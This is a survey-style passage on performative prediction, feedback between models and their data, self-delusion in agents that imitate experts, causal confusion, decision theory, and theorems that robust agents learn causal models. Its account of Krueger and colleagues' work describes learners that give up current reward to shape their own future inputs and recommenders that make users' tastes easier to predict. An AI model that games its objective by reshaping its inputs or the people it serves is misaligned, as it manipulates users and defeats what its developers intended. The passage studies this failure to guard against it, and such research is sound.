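But matching the outcomes is a weak standard when forecasts help produce them. In an extreme case, any probability p that a newspaper gives for a bank run becomes the true probability. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecast of 50% is also stable, because it is the best forecast for the data it produces, so retraining would never change it. Yet its expected squared error, p(1 − p) = 0.25, is the highest of any forecast, while a forecast of 0% would have no error and would prevent the run. Perdomo proves that a model can pass every test of whether its forecasts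 match the outcomes, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

### What past data reveal about the distribution map

To anticipate the effects of a new model, the school needs to know ε. Suppose its only records come from the year when it used θ = 0.2, with pass rates of 74% and 26%. These records show that μ + 0.2ε = 0.24, which has many solutions:

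| μ | ε | Pass rates at θ = 0.2 | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 74%, 26% | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 74%, 26% | 0.33 |
| 0.18 | 0.3 | 74%, 26% | 0.45 |

Records from a second model would help because they supply a second equation, which more pupils under the same model would not. If the pass rates were 70% and 30% before the school had a model, then μ = 0.2 and so ε = 0.2. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two years. An education authority could avoid that assumption by randomly assigning different models to different schools in the same year.

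Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the problem is general. Most models always give the same forecast to people with the same features. The records then never show what would have happened to such people with a different forecast, so without further assumptions the effect of the forecast isn't identifiable. They describe three situations in which it is:

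- **Random forecasts.** Some systems add noise to their outputs to protect privacy. People with the same features then get different forecasts by chance, and we can compare their outcomes. This works only for forecasts that those people had some chance of receiving.
- **Forecasts with a cutoff.** If a model labels people as high or low risk, those just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different labels. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff is the effect of the label. To apply it to people far from the cutoff, we have to assume that the label affects everyone equally.
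- **Forecasts more complicated than the world.** Suppose outcomes would follow a straight line in some feature x if there were no forecasts, and the model's forecasts include x². Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecasts. The conclusion is only as good as the assumption of a straight line.

All three require a record of the forecast each person received, which many organisations don't keep. In simulations based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trained models to predict outcomes from the features and the recorded forecasts. In each of the three situations, these models predicted better than models trained on features alone when a new forecasting model came into use. When the effect wasn't identifiable, adding the forecasts made predictions worse. The researchers advise changing a deployed model gradually, because conclusions about a model very different from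 the current one depend more on the assumptions.

### An experiment on search results

Search engines learn from clicks, which depend partly on the order of the results. The top result usually gets the most clicks, but click records alone can't show whether this is because of its position or its relevance. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, separated the two effects with a browser extension that rearranged search pages at random.

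The extension ran for five months on 85 volunteers' computers. For each search, it chose between the normal page and several altered ones. Some altered pages swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The extension kept the page invisible for the roughly 40 milliseconds the change took, and it gave the same arrangement to anyone who repeated a search. After discarding each volunteer's first four days and some unusable records, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

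The top result on Google got 43% of clicks in its normal place, 24% when swapped with the second result, and less than half its usual clicks when swapped with the third. On searches that normally show a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and also adding advertisements and boxes cut its clicks by 66%. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion after accusing it of similar conduct, demoting rival shopping services while displaying its own in boxes.

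Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. An engine that ranked results by clicks alone would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. The researchers describe all the rankings they tested as close to performatively stable. Relevance mattered too, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were put first.

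The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places. The researchers also assume that the order of results in one search doesn't affect clicks in later ones, so the experiment measures immediate reactions to a changed order. If an engine ranked results badly for months, people might learn to look further down the page.

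### Learners that gain by changing their data

Ordinary retraining fits the model to the latest data. It doesn't search for a model that would produce data that is easier to predict, so in the school example it stops at 0.25 instead of going on to 0.33. Other training methods can remove this limit without anyone intending it.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender system can raise its accuracy by learning what its users like, or by making their tastes easier to predict. Developers usually want only the first, but a measure of accuracy rewards both.

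They built two small tests in which a learner can gain by changing its data. The first is a prediction task with two random targets, both centred on zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner's forecast for one target is above 0.5, the other target is exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes worse forecasts now to get easier targets later.

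The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The designers instructed the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating more often than defecting counts as a failure, because it shows that the agent is giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances.

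Standard learning methods passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Each learner still optimised only for the current round, but selection favoured learners whose earlier behaviour had made their conditions easier.

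The same would happen in the school example. Suppose many schools use models with slightly different values of θ, and an authority repeatedly replaces the least accurate models with copies of the most accurate ones. The authority judges each model on results that the model influenced, so selection favours θ = 0.33.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs even without a population to select from, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that has been cooperating for a while mostly receives the reward for cooperating after cooperation, which is 0, while one that has been defecting mostly receives the reward for defecting after defection, which is −0.5. Comparing these rewards makes cooperation look better, although switching to cooperation always lowers the current reward. The previous move is a confounder because it affects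 the reward and tends to match the current move.

Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves the learners between copies of the environment after every step. When a learner makes its environment easier, another learner then gets the benefit. In the school example, if forecasts took a year to affect results and the models changed schools every year, selection would favour 0.25 again. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of the standard methods, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

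It didn't work well in a more realistic test, a simulated news service where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually ended up as a single type. The simulation shows that a change in the training method alone can increase the shift, but not how strongly real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built in how users react to articles.

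### Guarantees and margins of error under feedback

Standard learning theory gives limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample it learned from, assuming neither reacts to the model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive such limits for cases where the sample, the population or both react. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, a navigation app's forecasts might come true among its test users in San Francisco but be wrong in the rest of the Bay Area.

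Their running example is a job centre in Bavaria that gives training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They did the calculations on a 2% sample of labour records from the whole of Germany. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. If we treat these changes as responses to a model's predictions, then with 95% confidence the retrained model's error in the population is at most 0.3 higher than in the sample. This guarantee is loose, because the error is measured as logarithmic loss, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69. Sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the rest comes from the 3% of people whose data changed. Rodemann and colleagues present the figures as an illustration. The records don't include any predictions, so they can't show how many of the changes a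 real model would have caused.

Rodemann and colleagues also simulated a policy that gives fully effective training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers. The guarantee weakened as the policy helped more people. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The trade-off applies when nobody knows how people respond to predictions. An agency that varied its predictions at random would learn more about those responses by affecting more people.

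By the same analysis, the original model has the best guarantee. Each round of retraining weakens the guarantee because the limits have to cover every way people might respond. Retraining can still improve predictions, as in the school example, where it lowered the error from 0.194 to 0.1875. Rodemann and colleagues suggest keeping the original model and using the later data to estimate what share of people react to it.

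Feedback also affects margins of error. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, point out that an estimation error in one round changes the data in the next, so part of the error carries over. If V_t is the variance of a single estimated parameter after round t, then

V_{t+1} = g²V_t + S

where S is the variance from the latest sample and g is the share of the previous error that carries over. In the school example, g = ε = 0.2. If S stays the same, the variance settles at S/(1 − 0.04), only about 4% above S. With g = 0.8, it settles at S/0.36, or 2.8 times S. An analyst who treated each round as a separate study would then calculate 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

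The simulations by Gao and colleagues follow this pattern. In a model of a lending market, high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, which changes the data for the next round. Ignoring the inherited error made almost no difference when this feedback was mild, but when it was stronger, the intervals were too narrow even after many rounds of retraining. Training only once gave an interval that was valid for the model that fits the original data but often missed the stable point.

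Calculating correct intervals requires g, which depends on how the model changes the data. Gao and colleagues estimate this effect by also deploying slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the resulting data. Their method needs one altered version per parameter in every round, which is practical for a tax rate or a credit cutoff but not for a neural network with billions of parameters.

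In some systems, the designers already know how the model affects its data. Gao and colleagues also test their method on a language-model system with a *router*, a component that determines which responses the system samples. Those responses are used to train the router's next update, so the router influences its own training data. Because the sampling rule is part of the software, the researchers could calculate its effect on the data without deploying altered versions.

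## Agents that mistake their own actions for evidence

A model's outputs can affect its inputs even without retraining. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for predicting the next. The same happens when a robot imitates an expert by predicting what the expert would do and then doing it. In the training data, every earlier action came from the expert, who may have known things that the data don't record. Once the model acts, the earlier actions are its own, and treating them as evidence about those hidden facts is an error called *self-delusion*.

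### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each is equally likely to have the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O its contents. The causal graph has the arrows Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O, so the location of the prize is a confounder.

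Suppose we train a model on records of A and O, without Θ. It predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

Now let the model choose. Its prediction of the expert's action is half and half, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

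P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2. But a box picked at random contains the prize only half the time.

Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer. The intervention cuts the arrow from Θ to A, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) stays at one half. Back-door adjustment then gives

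P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The delusion makes the model's later decisions worse, but not its first choice, which can only be a guess. If the prize is worth $100 and someone offers $60 for the unopened box, a deluded model will refuse, although the box is worth only $50 on average.

In general, after an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

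P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if the hidden fact were θ. The action still matters through P(o | θ, a), because what we learn from a frog depends on which box it was in. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives 0/0, because the expert never finds a frog.

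### Several rounds

The first formula includes a factor P(a | θ) for every past action, so the error can grow over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an agent that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the probability that it is the best should fall. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. If the agent counts its own pull as evidence, the two factors combine to 6 × 1/3 = 2, and the failure makes arm 3 look *better*. The probabilities that arm 3 is the best are:

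| What has happened | Own pulls count as evidence | Own pulls count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One pull, no payout | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Four pulls, one payout | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Arm 3 paid out once in four pulls, as we would expect from a bad arm. The deluded agent still becomes almost certain that arm 3 is the best, because it treats its own four pulls as evidence.

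Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of agent three times for 20 rounds. The agent that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best arm in one run and spent most of its pulls on a bad arm in each of the other two. The agent that treated its actions as interventions tried several arms in every run and ended up mostly pulling the best one. The second agent's method is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*, an established way of balancing exploration and reward. The agent draws a value of the hidden fact from its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if that value were true.

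The two formulas agree if the agent can see the hidden fact. For example, if a label shows which box has the prize, the agent's choice can't add any information about it. The formulas also agree if the expert didn't know the hidden fact, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out. The difference is small when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, which may be common in practice.

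### Learning from one's own actions

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards, which normally prevents self-delusion. An agent that opens 1,000 boxes without knowing where the prizes are will find about 500 prizes, so it learns that a box it picks has a one-half chance of containing the prize. Ortega and colleagues add that in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the agent's action selects which distribution the next observation comes from and is not itself a random variable, much like the regime variable in Dawid's approach. But learning from its own actions doesn't always protect an agent from self-delusion, since Q-learning failed in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

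An imitator can learn the distinction from an expert who corrects it as it acts. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. In each training episode, only the expert knows Θ. The model predicts the expert's action, then draws an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The episode then continues from the action the model took.

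The model chose its earlier actions in the episode without knowing Θ, so they contain no information about it. Treating them as evidence would increase the model's prediction loss, so with enough training it learns to predict the expert's next action as if its own past actions were interventions. Observations still count as evidence, so the model trains on them in the usual way, by predicting what comes next.

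An older algorithm, DAgger, also has an expert label the situations a learner gets into, but for a different reason. A learner's mistakes can lead to situations missing from the expert's data, and DAgger fills in those gaps. A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would benefit little from DAgger, but when the expert acts on a fact hidden from the learner, even a perfect predictor needs the expert's corrections.

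Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Suppose a record shows that the expert opened box 1 and found the prize, but during training the model picks box 2. The record doesn't show what the model would have found there. We could switch to a record in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was in box 2 in all of those. No record shows the expert finding a frog. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

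Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that the model doesn't need the expert if it can learn from the results of its own actions. They describe an expert trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and so always profits. A model trained on the expert's trades alone predicts that any trade it makes will profit too. If it then trades and is retrained on the results, including its losses, it learns that its own trades profit only half the time.

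Retraining needs feedback on the model's actions, such as a trading loss, to correct its delusions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data, retraining will only confirm its delusions. This doesn't contradict Douglas and colleagues, because text that nobody checks contains no such feedback.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model's action serves as evidence about how it will act later. In an example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and all other sequences lose. If people play at random, 1/8 of them win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model that imitates winners will therefore start with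 a diamond only a third of the time, yet whenever it does, it then chooses two more diamonds and wins. Its first move is too cautious because it reflects how badly other players continue after a diamond.

Retraining the agent on its own winning games also fixes this. Each round of retraining doubles the odds that a winning game started with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit, and show that it improves small neural networks that play simple games.

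### Language models that read their own answers

People often write from knowledge that they don't spell out, so a language model trained on their text is in a similar position to the model with the boxes. Douglas and colleagues imagine asking a language model who wrote a certain paper. The model doesn't know and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, text that named an author usually came from someone who knew, so the model then predicts later text as if Maxwell were the author.

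Four studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether this happens, although none was designed to test for self-delusion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues come closest in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked it for a final answer, sometimes showing its first answer and sometimes hiding it. They also gave it advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed, disagreed or was blank.

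The model's first answer gives it no new information about the city, because it came from the same knowledge the model still has. But the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and only 13.1% when it was visible. With blank advice and a visible answer, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

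When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared. This doesn't fit the simplest version of self-delusion, in which the model treats its own answer as though a knowledgeable person had written it, because another model's answer should then have had a similar effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model tends to stay consistent with itself, or that its answer stands in for the evidence that led to it. The second explanation is close to what Ortega and colleagues describe.

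In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of the slot machine problem with ten buttons. The researchers showed the models histories of random button presses, with the last press repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, whatever it paid. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, though it tended to stick with the best button it had seen instead of trying others. The small model behaved like the deluded agents of Ortega and colleagues, but it may have been repeating a pattern without inferring which button was best. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

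A model's past mistakes can also make its later work less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each addition separately from earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, did not. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count in a simpler task that only required adding one at each step.

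Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict likely text. In human text, an error suggests a careless writer, who will probably make more. On this explanation, the hidden fact is the writer's competence, and the model lowers its performance to match its own record, much as the imitator in the card game was too cautious about its later moves.

To avoid self-delusion, a model has to distinguish its own text from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models made this distinction, but models trained only to predict text didn't. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The version without chat training showed no gap. In another model, examined at several stages of training, the gap first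 appeared after supervised training on an assistant's answers, and later stages extended and widened it.

However, a model can recognise its own text and still treat it as evidence. A deluded model would also become more certain after reading its own words. G. and Lindsey note that they used models well behind the leading ones and didn't test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and tool output.

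### Causal confusion in imitation

An agent may keep repeating itself because it has learned to rely on the wrong input, rather than because it is deluded about a hidden fact. This error is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car. The picture includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

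To see why training doesn't reveal the mistake, suppose the human driver brakes for 10 consecutive video frames in every 100, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake.

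De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors in a realistic driving game. A network that also received the car's recent positions predicted human driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one that received recent positions covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (an average of 6.5 against 3.4, though both figures varied widely). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*, where an imitator learns to repeat the previous action.

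Causal confusion comes from extra information, so covering the dashboard would correct the driving network's error. Self-delusion comes instead from missing information, and showing the agent where the prize is would prevent it.

When nobody knows which input is misleading, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. They let it drive with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's action depends most on which subset it uses. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look as they perform a task. *CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem in robotics, with a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl, which stops working when someone moves one of them.

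### Logs of decisions made for unrecorded reasons

An agent can also learn the wrong effect of an action before it has acted. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airlines, which charge more and sell more tickets during holidays. If the records don't show which days were holidays, a system that learns from them may conclude that raising prices increases sales. Similarly, a system trained on the hospital records from the earlier example, with severity left out, would withhold a treatment that works.

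Treating its own actions as interventions wouldn't help such a system, because its estimate of what an intervention does is wrong. Conversely, an agent with a perfect causal model of the two boxes will still draw false conclusions if it conditions on its own choice.

Companies that compare language models from usage records face the same problem. If people bring their hardest questions to the strongest model, they may appear least satisfied with it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies records in which something unrecorded about users affects both which model they choose and how satisfied they are. It proves that the effect of the choice is identifiable from a randomised experiment and simulated outputs from the models that users didn't choose. The usage records only make the estimate more precise.

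Imitating the decisions in a log has its own difficulties. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden variable. An airline's pricing experts know about holidays and local events that the data leave out. Changes in operating costs also move the final price, but the experts don't know about them when they set their profit margins. The recorded price is therefore

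price = what the experts intended + noise from costs

If high costs last for several days, recent prices help predict today's noise. An ordinary imitator would copy the noise as if the experts had intended it. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the price and that its values are independent once they are far enough apart in time. Older records can then serve as an instrument, because they help predict the current situation but contain no information about the current noise. The longer the noise lasts, the older these records must be, and the less they help predict the current situation.

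This method removes the noise, but it doesn't by itself prevent self-delusion. The imitator still uses past prices to infer what the experts knew, but once it is in use, it has set those prices itself.

### Whether an agent's choice can be evidence

The rule that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions resembles *causal decision theory*, under which an agent should judge an action by what it would cause, P(outcome | do(action)). Under the main alternative, *evidential decision theory*, an agent should use P(outcome | action) and choose the action that would be the best news.

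The prize-or-frog problem doesn't decide between causal and evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would condition on everything the agent knows, including that it picked the box at random. The probability of a prize given a random pick of box 1 is one half, with no need for the do-operator. On this view, the model's mistake was to apply a frequency from the expert's choices to a choice made at random.

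The theories disagree when the agent's own choice really is correlated with the hidden fact. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The expected amounts, given each choice, are

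- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box. They object that the causal rule leaves out good evidence, since people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars and people who take both rarely do.

Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. If p is the probability that it is there, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A friend who could see inside the closed box would always advise taking both. People who take one box end up richer, but only because the predictor offered them more.

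The causal answer depends on the order of events. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, intervening and conditioning would give the same result. Likewise, a causal decision theorist who could make a binding choice before the prediction would choose to take one box. This matters for software because a predictor could run a copy of a program to find out what it will do. A designer who expects such predictions can use only causal reasoning and still build a program that takes one box, because the design choice comes before the predictor fills the boxes.

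## Whether capable agents must learn causal models

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions still needs to know what those interventions will do. Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Many AI systems now handle a wide range of tasks without having a causal model built into them, which seems to support Brooks's view.

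*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes well enough with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Anyone who knows how the agent would act after each change can work out such a model. The result holds however the agent was built or trained.

An agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every change in the set, the errors in the recovered model's probabilities are roughly proportional to δ when δ is small. An optimal agent has no regret, and the exact graph and probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility can be recovered from its decisions.

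The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility but none of the other variables that the utility depends on. This is true of most forecasting and classification, but not of a robot that moves things around.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the changes.
- The agent copes with every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, including the hidden ones, and with every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its current value, such as fixing it at 1 or swapping 0 and 1.
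- Someone tells the agent which change has occurred.

Whoever recovers the model must also know the agent's utility function and the list of variables, which has to include all common causes. Even then, there are rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, and so never affects which decision is best.

### Reading a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y. The doctor can't tell who has which disease, so everyone in a population gets the same treatment. Suppose the painkiller's benefit minus its cost, in points invented for this illustration, is:

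| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −3 | 2 |
| With X | 3 | 5 |

We know these values, and we want to learn from the doctor's decisions how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

First, we ask what the doctor would do if a treatment had cured everyone of X. Let p be the share of these patients who would have Y, which is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). The painkiller is then worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. The doctor would withhold it, so p must be below 0.6.

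To find p exactly, we need a second intervention for which the best decision is different. If nobody had X and everybody had Y, the painkiller would be worth 2 points, so the doctor should give it. Now mix the two populations, with a share q of the patients from the first and the rest from the second. The painkiller's average value is

q(5p − 3) + 2(1 − q)

which is zero at q = 2/[5(1 − p)]. We ask the doctor about many values of q. If the decision flips from giving the painkiller to withholding it at q = 0.5, then p = 0.2.

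We do the same for a population in which everyone has X. This time we choose a second population with neither disease, because the painkiller is harmful there. If the decision flips when 40% of patients come from the first population, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.75. Y is more common when everyone has X than when nobody does, so X must affect Y. Fixing Y might show that 40% of patients have X whether or not they have Y, so Y doesn't affect X. We now have the graph X → Y and all its probabilities. In larger graphs, the proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards to their causes, fixing the variables that aren't on the path.

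In the original population, 42% of patients have Y. A doctor who knew the joint distribution but wrongly believed that Y causes X would expect curing X to leave that figure unchanged, and would therefore change the decision at q = 0.69. For mixtures between 0.5 and 0.69, this doctor would give a painkiller that does more harm than good, losing up to 0.76 points per patient.

The converse of the theorem also holds. Someone with the causal model can calculate the best decision after any of these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is roughly proportional to the error. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with all these changes is equivalent to learning a causal model.

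The theorem doesn't establish where an agent would get the necessary information. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data are almost never enough without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt therefore see a hidden causal discovery problem in some ordinary machine learning tasks. For example, a classifier that has to cope with any change to its features or labels must find out which causes which. Labelled data from one environment aren't enough to determine this, but unlabelled data from changed environments might be. If changing the labels also changes the features, then the labels are a cause of the features.

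### Agents that make mistakes

If we allow some regret, the doctor's decision could flip at other values of q. If regret never exceeds 0.1 points, the flip could come anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525. Our estimate of how common Y is would then be between 0.16 and 0.24 without X, and between 0.63 and 0.88 with X. These estimates are imprecise, but they still show that X affects Y. If regret can be as high as 0.4 points, the ranges are 0 to 0.33 and 0.31 to 1. These overlap, so we could miss the arrow from X to Y.

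These are worst cases. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, in which either X caused Y or Y caused X. Their method found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any change.

The method succeeded partly because the simulated agents chose at random whenever both decisions were within the allowed regret. It estimates the flip point by trying random values of q and counting how often the agent makes each decision. A doctor who tossed a coin for every q between 0.4 and 0.6 would still give the painkiller in half of all mixtures, which leads to the correct estimate of 0.5. A cautious doctor who always withheld it in that range would flip at 0.4, and we would wrongly conclude that nobody without X has Y.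 Real agents may well have consistent biases like this.

### Actions that change the environment

The first assumption rules out agents that affect their surroundings, as most do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents, including ones that make a series of decisions with incomplete information. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent's decisions are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

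The extension needs additional knowledge. The method in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, requires us to already know which variables the decision directly affects, how it affects them, and how they are connected to their other causes. It also requires the agent to be optimal.

In the paper's example, an AI system decides each day whether to turn on a sprinkler. The system knows what month it is, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. Under the paper's assumptions, we start with the whole causal graph and the chance of wet grass for every combination of rain and sprinkler. We could then infer from the system's decisions how often it rains in each month. But we would have supplied the sprinkler's effect ourselves, and the effects of an agent's actions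 are often the causal knowledge we care about most.

### New goals and new environments

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of its environment and can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its policy determines P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

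√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition happens half the time, an agent that is optimal for sequences of up to 51 subgoals determines the transition's probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would have to handle sequences of up to 501 subgoals for the same precision. Agents can miss rare transitions. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the 51-subgoal agent's error could be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

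In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. We can apply Nayebi's version to a robot and a door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most k times in n pushes, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than k times. With ten pushes, the best first move is right for k = 0 to 6 and left from k = 7. To estimate the door's chance of opening, Nayebi's formula takes the number of values of k for which the robot turns right, subtracts one half and divides by n, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

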